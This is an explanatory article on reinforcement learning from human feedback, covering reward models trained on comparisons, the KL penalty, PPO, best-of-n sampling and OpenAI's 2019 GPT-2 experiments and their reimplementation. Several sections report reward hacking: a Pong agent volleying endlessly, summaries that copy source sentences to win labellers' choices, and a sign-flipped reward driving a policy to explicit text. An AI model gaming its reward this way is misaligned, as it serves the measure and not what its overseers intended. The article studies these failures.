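# Learning reward models from human comparisons to fine-tune language models

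## From comparisons to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of fine-tuning a language model to write responses people prefer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this in a first stage called pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues into gambling legislation and the rights of plant breeders.

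RLHF grew out of work on simulated robots and video games, and researchers first applied it to large pretrained language models in 2019. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with other kinds of fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF's main role in this combination is to train style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

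The developer first fine-tunes the pretrained model on example responses to produce a supervised model. This model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and paid labellers pick the better one. Each choice is a comparison. A second language model, altered to output a single number, is trained on the comparisons to score preferred responses above rejected ones. This is the reward model. Finally, a copy of the supervised model, called the policy, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from the reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised model.

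Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, so a reward model replaces the labellers during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-2 and trained each policy on 2 million sampled responses. Its largest reward models were trained on about 60,000 human comparisons.

### Why comparisons and not ratings

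In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. Their labellers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip that better served a goal stated in a sentence or two. Each choice took three to five seconds. One network fitted a reward function to the choices while another learned to act to earn that reward. In eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 choices per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 choices each; on Qbert the agent never learned to beat the first level. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function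 was available, using 900 choices made in under an hour.

The same paper also compares the two kinds of label, using a program that knew the true reward, instead of people, to supply either comparisons or the exact total reward for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that predicting totals became a hard regression problem. On Atari, where they reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. Because no people took part in these tests, the claim about human consistency rests on the researchers' experience. Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience with text. In their early trials, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently on an absolute scale. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful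 as numerical labels.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared two loss functions for training a reward model on human ratings of news summaries. The learned reward replaced ROUGE, a common reward in summarisation systems of the time, which measures how many word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. The training data came from an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles, with each summary rated from −1 to 1 by five crowd workers. One loss was regression on the average rating. The other converted the ratings into pairs and trained the model to pick the higher-rated summary in each. In all six architectures tested, the pairwise version ranked summaries slightly more as the human raters did. For the best architecture, the rank correlation rose from 0.487 to 0.505. The ROUGE variants scored between 0.26 and 0.29, even though ROUGE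 requires a human-written summary for comparison and the learned reward does not.

Böhm and colleagues then trained the same summariser once with the learned reward and once with ROUGE, and asked three people to rate the summaries of 20 articles. The summaries trained with the learned reward averaged 2.20 out of 3, against 1.75 for ROUGE. They were rated higher on 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE summaries were rated higher on 15%. The evaluation is small, and reinforcement learning trained only the component that selects sentences, while a separately trained component rephrased them. Ziegler and colleagues concurrently fine-tuned a whole language model against a learned reward.

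Each comparison records which response a person preferred but not by how much. Estimating the size of the gap requires looking at the pattern across many choices and making an assumption about how people choose.

### The pairwise loss

The usual assumption is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a strength p greater than zero, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

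P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the formula differently in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Suppose a labeller perceives each response's true score plus random noise and chooses the response whose score looks higher. If the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, which has a skewed bell shape, the logistic formula follows exactly. Because this derivation assumes one true score per response, the formula treats disagreement between groups of labellers with opposite tastes as noise.

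To fit the reward model, the developer maximises the probability it gives to the choices that labellers actually made. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns this into a loss to minimise, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Some papers print the same quantity as log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller will choose A is σ(1) = 0.731. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. The less likely choice also produces a larger correction to the scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a size of one minus the predicted probability of the actual choice, which is 0.269 if the labeller chooses A and 0.731 if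 the labeller chooses B.

If a labeller carelessly picks the option that the reward model scores 10 points lower, the loss on that comparison is about 10, which gives a single mistake a lot of influence. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people err at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that the labeller had responded at random. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice from falling below 0.05 and the loss on one comparison from exceeding about 3.0. Later work on language models mostly uses the formula without this change.

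The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.2, which still differ by 1, so the probability and the loss are unchanged. The added constant can differ between prompts, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore don't fix the zero point of the reward for any prompt, and a score of 3 on one prompt against 1 on another is no evidence that labellers would rate the first response higher.

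Researchers choose the reward's zero point by convention. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. The comparisons do determine the scale, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Rescaling the reward afterwards changes how it trades off against the penalty for drift.

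The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a randomly initialized linear function, which maps the network's internal state at one position to a single number. That position is usually the EOS token, the special token that ends a response. In a batch of responses of unequal length, padding tokens fill the space after the shorter ones, so the code has to find the last token that is not padding. Stiennon and colleagues initialized the reward model from the supervised model. Developers commonly train the reward model for one pass over the comparisons, because it soon overfits a small set of human choices.

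### The objective and its optimum

A policy that maximises the score alone will find responses that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. Christiano and colleagues saw an early case when they trained a reward function only on clips from the start of training: on Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and volleyed endlessly. A reward model is trustworthy on responses like those the labellers compared. The standard remedy is to reward the policy π for its score and charge it for distance from the reference model ρ:

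expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π, ρ),

where x is a prompt and y a response. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of log(π(y) / ρ(y)). It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of a nat in units of reward.

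Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps responses within the range on which the reward model was trained and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula. For a single prompt, define

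q(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting q into the objective and collecting terms leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π, q).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals q, so q is the optimum. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels, so the reward's unfixed zero point does not affect the optimum either.

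Suppose two responses have reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1. At β = 0.5 the weights are 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 and 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.739, so the second response gets a probability of 0.739 / 1.639, or 0.45, and the policy still slightly favours the first. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.41 nats. Always choosing the second response would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, which is worse overall than keeping the reference policy. Reducing β fivefold to 0.1 raises the second weight to 0.1 × exp(10), about 2,203, and the second response's probability to 0.9996.

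Nobody can compute q for real text, because Z runs over every possible response. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even the 24-token continuations in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues number more than 10 to the power 112. Training has to approach the optimum through samples. (Direct preference optimisation, a later method, rearranges the formula for q so that the policy can learn from comparisons with no separate reward model.)

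### How PPO trains the policy

Most of the early experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). When PPO is applied to text, each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the episode ends with the EOS token.

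Each round begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates a response to each, and the program stores the probability the policy gave to every token. The reward model then gives each finished response one score. The program assigns this score to the last token but applies the penalty to every token. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, log(π(y) / ρ(y)) is a sum with one term per token, and the program subtracts β times each term from that token's reward. If a term is negative, subtracting it adds a small amount to the reward. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward at the end counts in full at the first token.

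One score at the end gives little indication of which tokens deserved it. PPO therefore uses a value network, a model that predicts at each position the reward still to come. The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than the value network had predicted. Schulman and colleagues compute it from one-step surprises. The surprise at a token is its own reward, plus the predicted value after it, minus the predicted value before it. The advantage is that surprise plus all later ones, each shrunk by a further factor λ between 0 and 1. (The paper prints the exponent of the last factor as T − t + 1; counting the terms gives T − t − 1.)

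The table below follows a three-token response with a score of 1.0, β = 0.1 and invented predictions.

| Token | log(π/ρ) | Reward | Predicted value before | Surprise (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.24 |
| second | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| third | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the predicted value, so the first token gets credit for a good ending. With λ = 0, its advantage is negative because the predicted value fell from 0.70 to 0.60 after the policy wrote it. Intermediate values of λ balance the noise in real outcomes against the errors of the value network.

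The policy update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so PPO takes several update steps on the same batch; Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, and PPO measures the change as the ratio of each token's new probability to its stored one. For each token, it maximises the smaller of two quantities: the ratio times the advantage, and the same product with the ratio clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2.

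With an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped and clipped quantities are 3.0 and 2.4. The smaller one, 2.4, stays the same if the ratio rises further, so this token contributes no gradient. If the ratio is 0.5, the quantities are 1.0 and 1.6. The unclipped one is now smaller, so the gradient still raises the token's probability. For negative advantages, the directions are reversed. Clipping thus removes the incentive to keep moving the ratio in a direction that has already improved the objective, but still allows moves in the wrong direction to be corrected. Large changes remain possible because updates from other tokens in the batch can also move the ratio.

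Schulman and colleagues measured the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run on each task got 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. Clipping with ε = 0.2 gave 0.82, and the best variant that used a KL penalty instead gave 0.74. Those policies were small networks that started from random weights. Researchers disagree about whether a pretrained language model needs the same protection, and Zeng and colleagues cite work arguing that updates to such a model are not noisy enough to justify it.

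Clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but it compares the policy only with its version at the start of each batch. The KL penalty compares the policy with the fixed reference model, so it limits how far the policy moves from that model over the whole run.

The round ends with an update to the value network, which trains to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, counts four models in the full procedure. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues they are these:

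| Model | Starts from | Changes during PPO? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | supervised model | yes | next-token probabilities |
| Reference model | supervised model | no | next-token probabilities, for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | supervised model, then trained on comparisons | no | one score per response |
| Value network | reward model | yes | one prediction per token |

At their largest size, 6.7 billion parameters each, the four models total nearly 27 billion parameters, not counting the gradients and optimiser state for the two models being trained. Sharing parameters between the policy and value networks would save memory, but Stiennon and colleagues got lower rewards when they tried it. Keeping the networks separate prevents early updates to the value predictions from damaging the pretrained policy.

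### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. It draws n responses from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so their zero point and scale have no effect. However, the model must generate n responses for every answer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, the best of 64 responses outperformed the policy trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

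Selection also moves the distribution of responses away from the reference model, and a short formula gives the distance:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive it, we replace each response's score with its rank u, the share of the model's responses that score lower. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest of n draws has density n × u^(n − 1). The KL divergence is the logarithm of this density averaged over the largest draw. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

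The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. Because growth is logarithmic, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, a failure known as overoptimisation.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which many papers state as an exact result, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. That probability is tiny for a long response sampled at ordinary randomness,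 so the formula is close. It can be far off for one-word answers or for a model that keeps repeating itself. They also bound the win rate, the share of prompts on which the selected response beats a fresh single draw. With the reward model itself as judge, the win rate cannot exceed n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4.

KL divergence from the supervised model is not a reliable measure for comparing best-of-n sampling with PPO, because a policy can move away from that model in ways that don't increase its reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, labellers judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the supervised model.

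## GPT-2 trained on style and summary comparisons (2019)

Ziegler and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In two of them, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book, and labellers picked the happiest continuation or the most vividly descriptive one. In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (the CNN/DM dataset) or posts from Reddit (the TL;DR dataset). TL;DR stands for "too long; didn't read", and people put it before a summary of their own post. A few thousand comparisons were enough for the style tasks. On the summary tasks, labellers preferred the policy's output to human-written summaries by a wide margin, but most of that output was sentences copied from the source.

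### Loss and settings

The main experiments used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For the style tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus, the collection of books that also supplied the prompts. For the summary tasks, they started most runs from the pretrained GPT-2, without first fine-tuning it on example summaries. The model at the start of a run (the "untuned model") also served as the reference model.

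Labellers picked the best of four responses rather than two, because someone who has already read a long article can judge two more summaries of it cheaply. The reward model's predicted probability that a labeller picks response b is

P(b) = exp(r(b)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4))),

and the loss is −log P(b). With only two responses this is the pairwise loss. If the scores are 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the first response has a predicted probability of 0.53, and the loss is 0.63 if the labeller picks it. Four equal scores give a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.39. A choice records that the winner beat the other three, but not how those three rank among themselves. The equation in the paper lacks its minus sign, and anyone who minimised it as printed would train the reward model to score the chosen response lowest.

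The reward model started from the untuned model and trained for one pass over the comparisons. PPO then ran for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response.

| Setting | Style tasks | Summary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 32 to 64 tokens | up to 500 tokens |
| Response | 24 tokens | up to 75 tokens |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.5 (CNN/DM), 0.7 (TL;DR) |
| Reward model batch size | 8 | 32 |
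| Reward model learning rate | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PPO batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| PPO learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL penalty | β varies to reach 10 nats (sentiment) or 6 nats (descriptiveness) | β fixed at 0.1 (CNN/DM) or 0.03 (TL;DR) |
| Fixed score of −1 unless the response has | a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 | a line break between tokens 55 and 75 |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and values below 1 favour the more likely tokens. The researchers used the rule in the last row to cut each response at a natural stopping point before showing it to a labeller.

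β had to vary on the style tasks because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. The program measured how far the divergence was from its target as a fraction of the target, limited this error to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the error. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2%, so doubling it took at least 35 adjustments.

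### 5,000 comparisons for style

A controlled version of the sentiment task used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a simulated labeller instead of human ones. The researchers trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to score how positive a text was, and the simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest score. A policy trained using 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

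Because the true reward was known, the researchers could also estimate the best reward attainable at a given KL divergence. They drew many continuations from the untuned model and reweighted them using the formula for the optimal policy. (The paper writes this formula with exp(βr), so β there is the inverse of the penalty coefficient.) After 2 million episodes, PPO was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Without the KL penalty, the policy reached a classifier score of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive, but it produced continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily".

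For the tasks with human labellers, each evaluation compared two models on 1,024 prompts. For each prompt, three people each chose the best of four continuations, two from each model, and the majority decided. Policies trained on 5,000 comparisons beat the untuned model on 88% of prompts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Policies trained on 20,000 comparisons were barely better, beating the 5,000-comparison versions on 52% and 53% of prompts. For sentiment, 2,500 comparisons were enough, but a descriptiveness policy trained on 2,500 did poorly, which the researchers attributed to randomness in reinforcement learning.

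The sentiment policy trained on human choices also beat the one trained on the review classifier, winning on 77% of prompts. The paper's samples suggest why. In the middle of a scene between two characters, Gunnar and Ailia, the classifier-trained policy wrote "I love this whole room", which would suit a hotel review. The policy trained on human choices had its own habit of mentioning smiles, which appear in seven of its nine sample continuations and in none of the untuned model's.

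Scale AI supplied the labellers for all these contests, as it had for the training comparisons. A high win rate therefore shows that the policy learned what these labellers choose. Ziegler and colleagues warned that this might differ from what the researchers wanted, and it did on the summary tasks.

### Summaries that copy

The main summary policies used 60,000 labels each. The table gives the share of 1,024 articles or posts on which most labellers preferred the policy's summary.

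| Opponent of the 60,000-label policy | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Same method, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Same method, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones by a wide margin, but they preferred lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences, to the policy. Lead-3 beat the human-written summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Rankings by ROUGE, which measures word overlap, were different. The supervised model with further training on 60,000 labels had the highest ROUGE scores of the trained models on both datasets. Labellers preferred the policy to that model, but the policy's ROUGE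 scores were lower than even the plain supervised model's.

OpenAI's own account of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source. The remaining sentences were copied whole. The researchers also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for statements that the source did not support.

| Summaries from | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DM |
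|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 60,000-label policy | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human-written references | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |

A sentence lifted whole from an article usually stays true. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a false one. Training the supervised model on 60,000 labels hardly improved its accuracy, so the high accuracy of the main policy seems to come from copying. (In the text of the paper the policy is 90% and 95% accurate, but the counts work out at 87% and 97%.)

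The policy varied where it copied from. It reproduced the first three words of the source in 28% of Reddit summaries and 78% of news summaries, but when the source opened with an uninformative preamble such as "hi" or "okay", it did so in only 0.2% and 1.4%. The untuned model almost never copied preambles either, so Ziegler and colleagues could not establish that the reward model had learned anything from the labellers beyond a preference for copying.

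### What the labellers were choosing

The written instructions for the Reddit task defined a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own. They told labellers to penalise summaries containing information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying. The untuned model occasionally copied from the text, and its summaries were accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying.

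This explains why copied summaries beat inaccurate paraphrases, but not why they beat the human-written references, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI inferred from the results, without observing the labellers, that they wanted to work quickly and had adopted the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking whether a sentence appears in the source takes far less time than judging whether a paraphrase is accurate.

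To measure agreement, the researchers sent 5% of queries to five labellers each, and two authors also answered 100 of these queries. The sample contained only responses from the untuned model.

| Chance that both pick the same response out of four | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeller | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
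| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers, but the appendix table, reproduced here, gives those figures for pairs of labellers. On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the authors, which would be expected if they shared a rule that the authors did not. However, the difference is only slightly larger than the margins of error, and sentiment shows the opposite pattern. Even the authors disagreed with one another on about four choices in ten. People weigh faults in a summary, such as missing information or clumsy wording, differently. Honest judgements varied so much that careless labellers were hard to spot.

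Later evidence partly supports the labellers' judgements on news. Stiennon and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the 2019 experiment, trained their labellers closely and still found that they rated lead-3 above the CNN/DM references, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Lead-3 summaries are about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher than the references, at 5.68, after a correction for length. The researchers reviewed 143 of these judgements and looked closely at the 20 in which a labeller had rated lead-3 at least three points higher. In 13 of the 20, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The references are highlights from the news sites, written for readers who have already seen the headline.

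On Reddit posts, by contrast, the better-trained labellers rated simple copying poorly. This makes lead-3's 97% win rate over the Reddit references in 2019 harder to defend, although some of those references were bad. For example, the entire reference for a long post about a musician was "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

### Online, offline and batched collection

A reward model trained only on the untuned model's responses may score a changed policy's responses badly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected most of the summary comparisons online, meaning that labellers judged the current policy's responses while PPO was running. The number of labels required before episode n was

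l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²),

where N₀ is the number collected before PPO starts and N is the final total. The schedule puts most of the labelling early: halfway through the run, three quarters of the additional labels are in. PPO paused whenever the labels fell behind. The program retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time from the untuned model and on all the labels so far. In the offline version, every label came from the untuned model's responses before PPO began.

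Online and offline policies performed about equally on style, with the offline policies winning 50% of prompts for sentiment and 48% for descriptiveness. On summaries, the online policy won 65% of news articles against an offline policy trained on the same number of labels. For Reddit, the figure is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table. The researchers also found that the offline policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

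The advantage is less certain than it looks from these percentages. With 1,024 articles the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but each result compares one training run with another, and runs varied a great deal. On Reddit, the 60,000-label policy won only 40% of posts against the 30,000-label policy, a result that the extra labels are unlikely to explain. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that the online policy's three-point lead in average ROUGE on news could be largely noise, which was expensive to check because it meant repeating runs with human labellers.

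Online collection also made the work harder. Labelling, reward model training and PPO ran as one distributed system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find the bug. According to OpenAI, labellers typically had to return labels within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. Scale AI mixed in test questions with known answers to catch poor labellers, but it had built these from the untuned model's responses, so they became distinguishable from the real questions as the policy changed. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's choices.

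The researchers recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead. The reward model stays frozen during each PPO run, and the resulting policy generates the responses for the next batch of comparisons. Labels can take days to arrive without delaying a run, and researchers can debug each component separately. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches and supervised labellers more closely.

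Online collection has since produced stronger results in simulation. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared offline, batched and online training on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. The batched version retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 choices, and the online version updated both after every 64. Both versions did much better than offline training. The best version also chose which responses to compare. For each prompt, it sampled 16 responses, used 100 small networks to predict the outcome of every possible pairing, and submitted the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline training on 200,000.

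Earlier online algorithms tended to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal of every response. A larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the labels and also judged the final comparisons. Because it produces labels immediately and applies the same criteria throughout, the experiment does not test the difficulty of controlling label quality that arose in 2019.

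### Sharing weights between the reward model and the policy

Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to combine the reward model and the policy, which both start as copies of the same language model, into a single network with two outputs. They hoped that sharing weights would save computation and help the reward model keep up with the policy, making the reward model harder to exploit. The attempts failed because the reward model overfitted its labels. The policy trained on 2 million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, so keeping the reward model accurate while the policy's updates changed the shared weights took many passes over the same labels.

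In later work, the policy and value networks shared most of their weights. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes a design that keeps one base model in memory during PPO and adds two small sets of trainable weights, one for each network. A variant in which both networks used the same added weights performed worse.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, used one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the policy and the reward model. The model generates scores for several responses as ordinary text and is rewarded when its ranking matches the labelled one. It also scores its own answers to open-ended prompts. It trains on judging in the same batches as its other tasks. The combined model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, against 42.24 for a policy trained with a separate reward model. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, it scored 85.15, against 83.55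 for the separate reward model.

### The reversed reward

During the sentiment experiments, a change meant only to tidy the code reversed the sign of the reward. The intended reward is r − βk, where k is log(π/ρ). Reversing all of it gives −r + βk, which rewards the policy for moving away from fluent text and would normally produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, giving −r − βk, so the policy stayed fluent while it was optimized for the lowest possible scores.

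Ziegler and colleagues do not give the faulty code. In a video script about the incident, a forum user called Writer and a co-author, Jai, offer a plausible reconstruction in which the error reversed the sign of both the penalty term and the total that contained it. The penalty would have changed sign twice and worked as intended, while r changed sign only once, leaving −r − βk.

The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even if they were cheerful. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even after innocuous prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt a run, similar to the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

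## Reimplementing the 2019 code

Ziegler and colleagues released code for offline training with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It contains many steps that their paper omits or mentions only in passing, some of which change the results. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra documented these steps in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) and rewrote the program in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. On the two style tasks, the rewrite's learning curves (plots of reward, KL divergence and other measurements during training) nearly matched those of OpenAI's program.

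These curves compare the rewrite with the 2019 code run on the same substitute data, not with the results in the 2019 paper. The plots that vwxyzjn published in *lm-human-preference-details*, the project's code repository, cover ten random seeds per task. No people judged the resulting text, and the reward models were trained on comparisons that OpenAI had collected for responses from the larger, 774-million-parameter model. The match therefore shows that the rewrite does the same calculations as the 2019 code, but not how much people would like the text its policies write.

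### Getting the original to run

OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* repository is now archived, and OpenAI warns that the code may no longer work because its files moved from Google's cloud storage to Microsoft's. Some of the data was lost or corrupted, so Hugging Face substituted similar public datasets. The original program cut each book excerpt so that it began after one full stop and ended at another. The substitute book dataset is already split into sentences, in lower case and with spaces around the punctuation, as in "it was n't remarkable ; it was awful ." Hugging Face could not say whether this affected performance.

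The program also needs specific hardware. It splits each batch across eight GPUs and cannot use gradient accumulation, which would process the batch in smaller pieces. One Nvidia V100 GPU runs out of memory, and so do eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each. Newer A100 GPUs have enough memory but cannot run TensorFlow 1, the library OpenAI used to write the program, probably because they need CUDA 11, a version of Nvidia's GPU software newer than the required TensorFlow release supports. Hugging Face blames an incompatibility with CUDA 8 and later, but that cannot be right because OpenAI's installation instructions call for CUDA 10.0. Only a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100s worked, and in 2023 only Amazon rented these out, at $31.21 an hour.

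### Padding, positions and sampling

The reward model reads the prompt and the response together. On the style tasks, the program allots 64 tokens to the prompt and 24 to the response, and pads shorter prompts with a special token. GPT-2 has no padding token because its pretraining joined documents end to end, which made padding unnecessary. OpenAI's code used a token ID outside the vocabulary, while the reimplementation adds a new token.

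GPT-2 also adds a learned vector to each token according to its position in the text, so padding must not use up positions. Suppose the prompt is "usually", followed by two padding tokens, and the response is ", he would". OpenAI's program gives the six tokens the positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the comma is at position 1, as it would be without padding. It also hides the padding from the rest of the network. Hugging Face's library, transformers, is designed for padding on the left. With left padding and corrected positions, its outputs matched those of OpenAI's program to within rounding. But during generation transformers computes the positions itself, and the output collapsed when the researchers also supplied them.

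The 2019 code always samples 24 response tokens, even if one of them is the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. EOS has no role in the style tasks because a separate rule later cuts the response at a full stop. The transformers library stops at EOS by default. The model's stored configuration overrides any new one that switches EOS off, so the researchers reimplementing the code had to edit the stored configuration. OpenAI's later summarisation code does stop at EOS.

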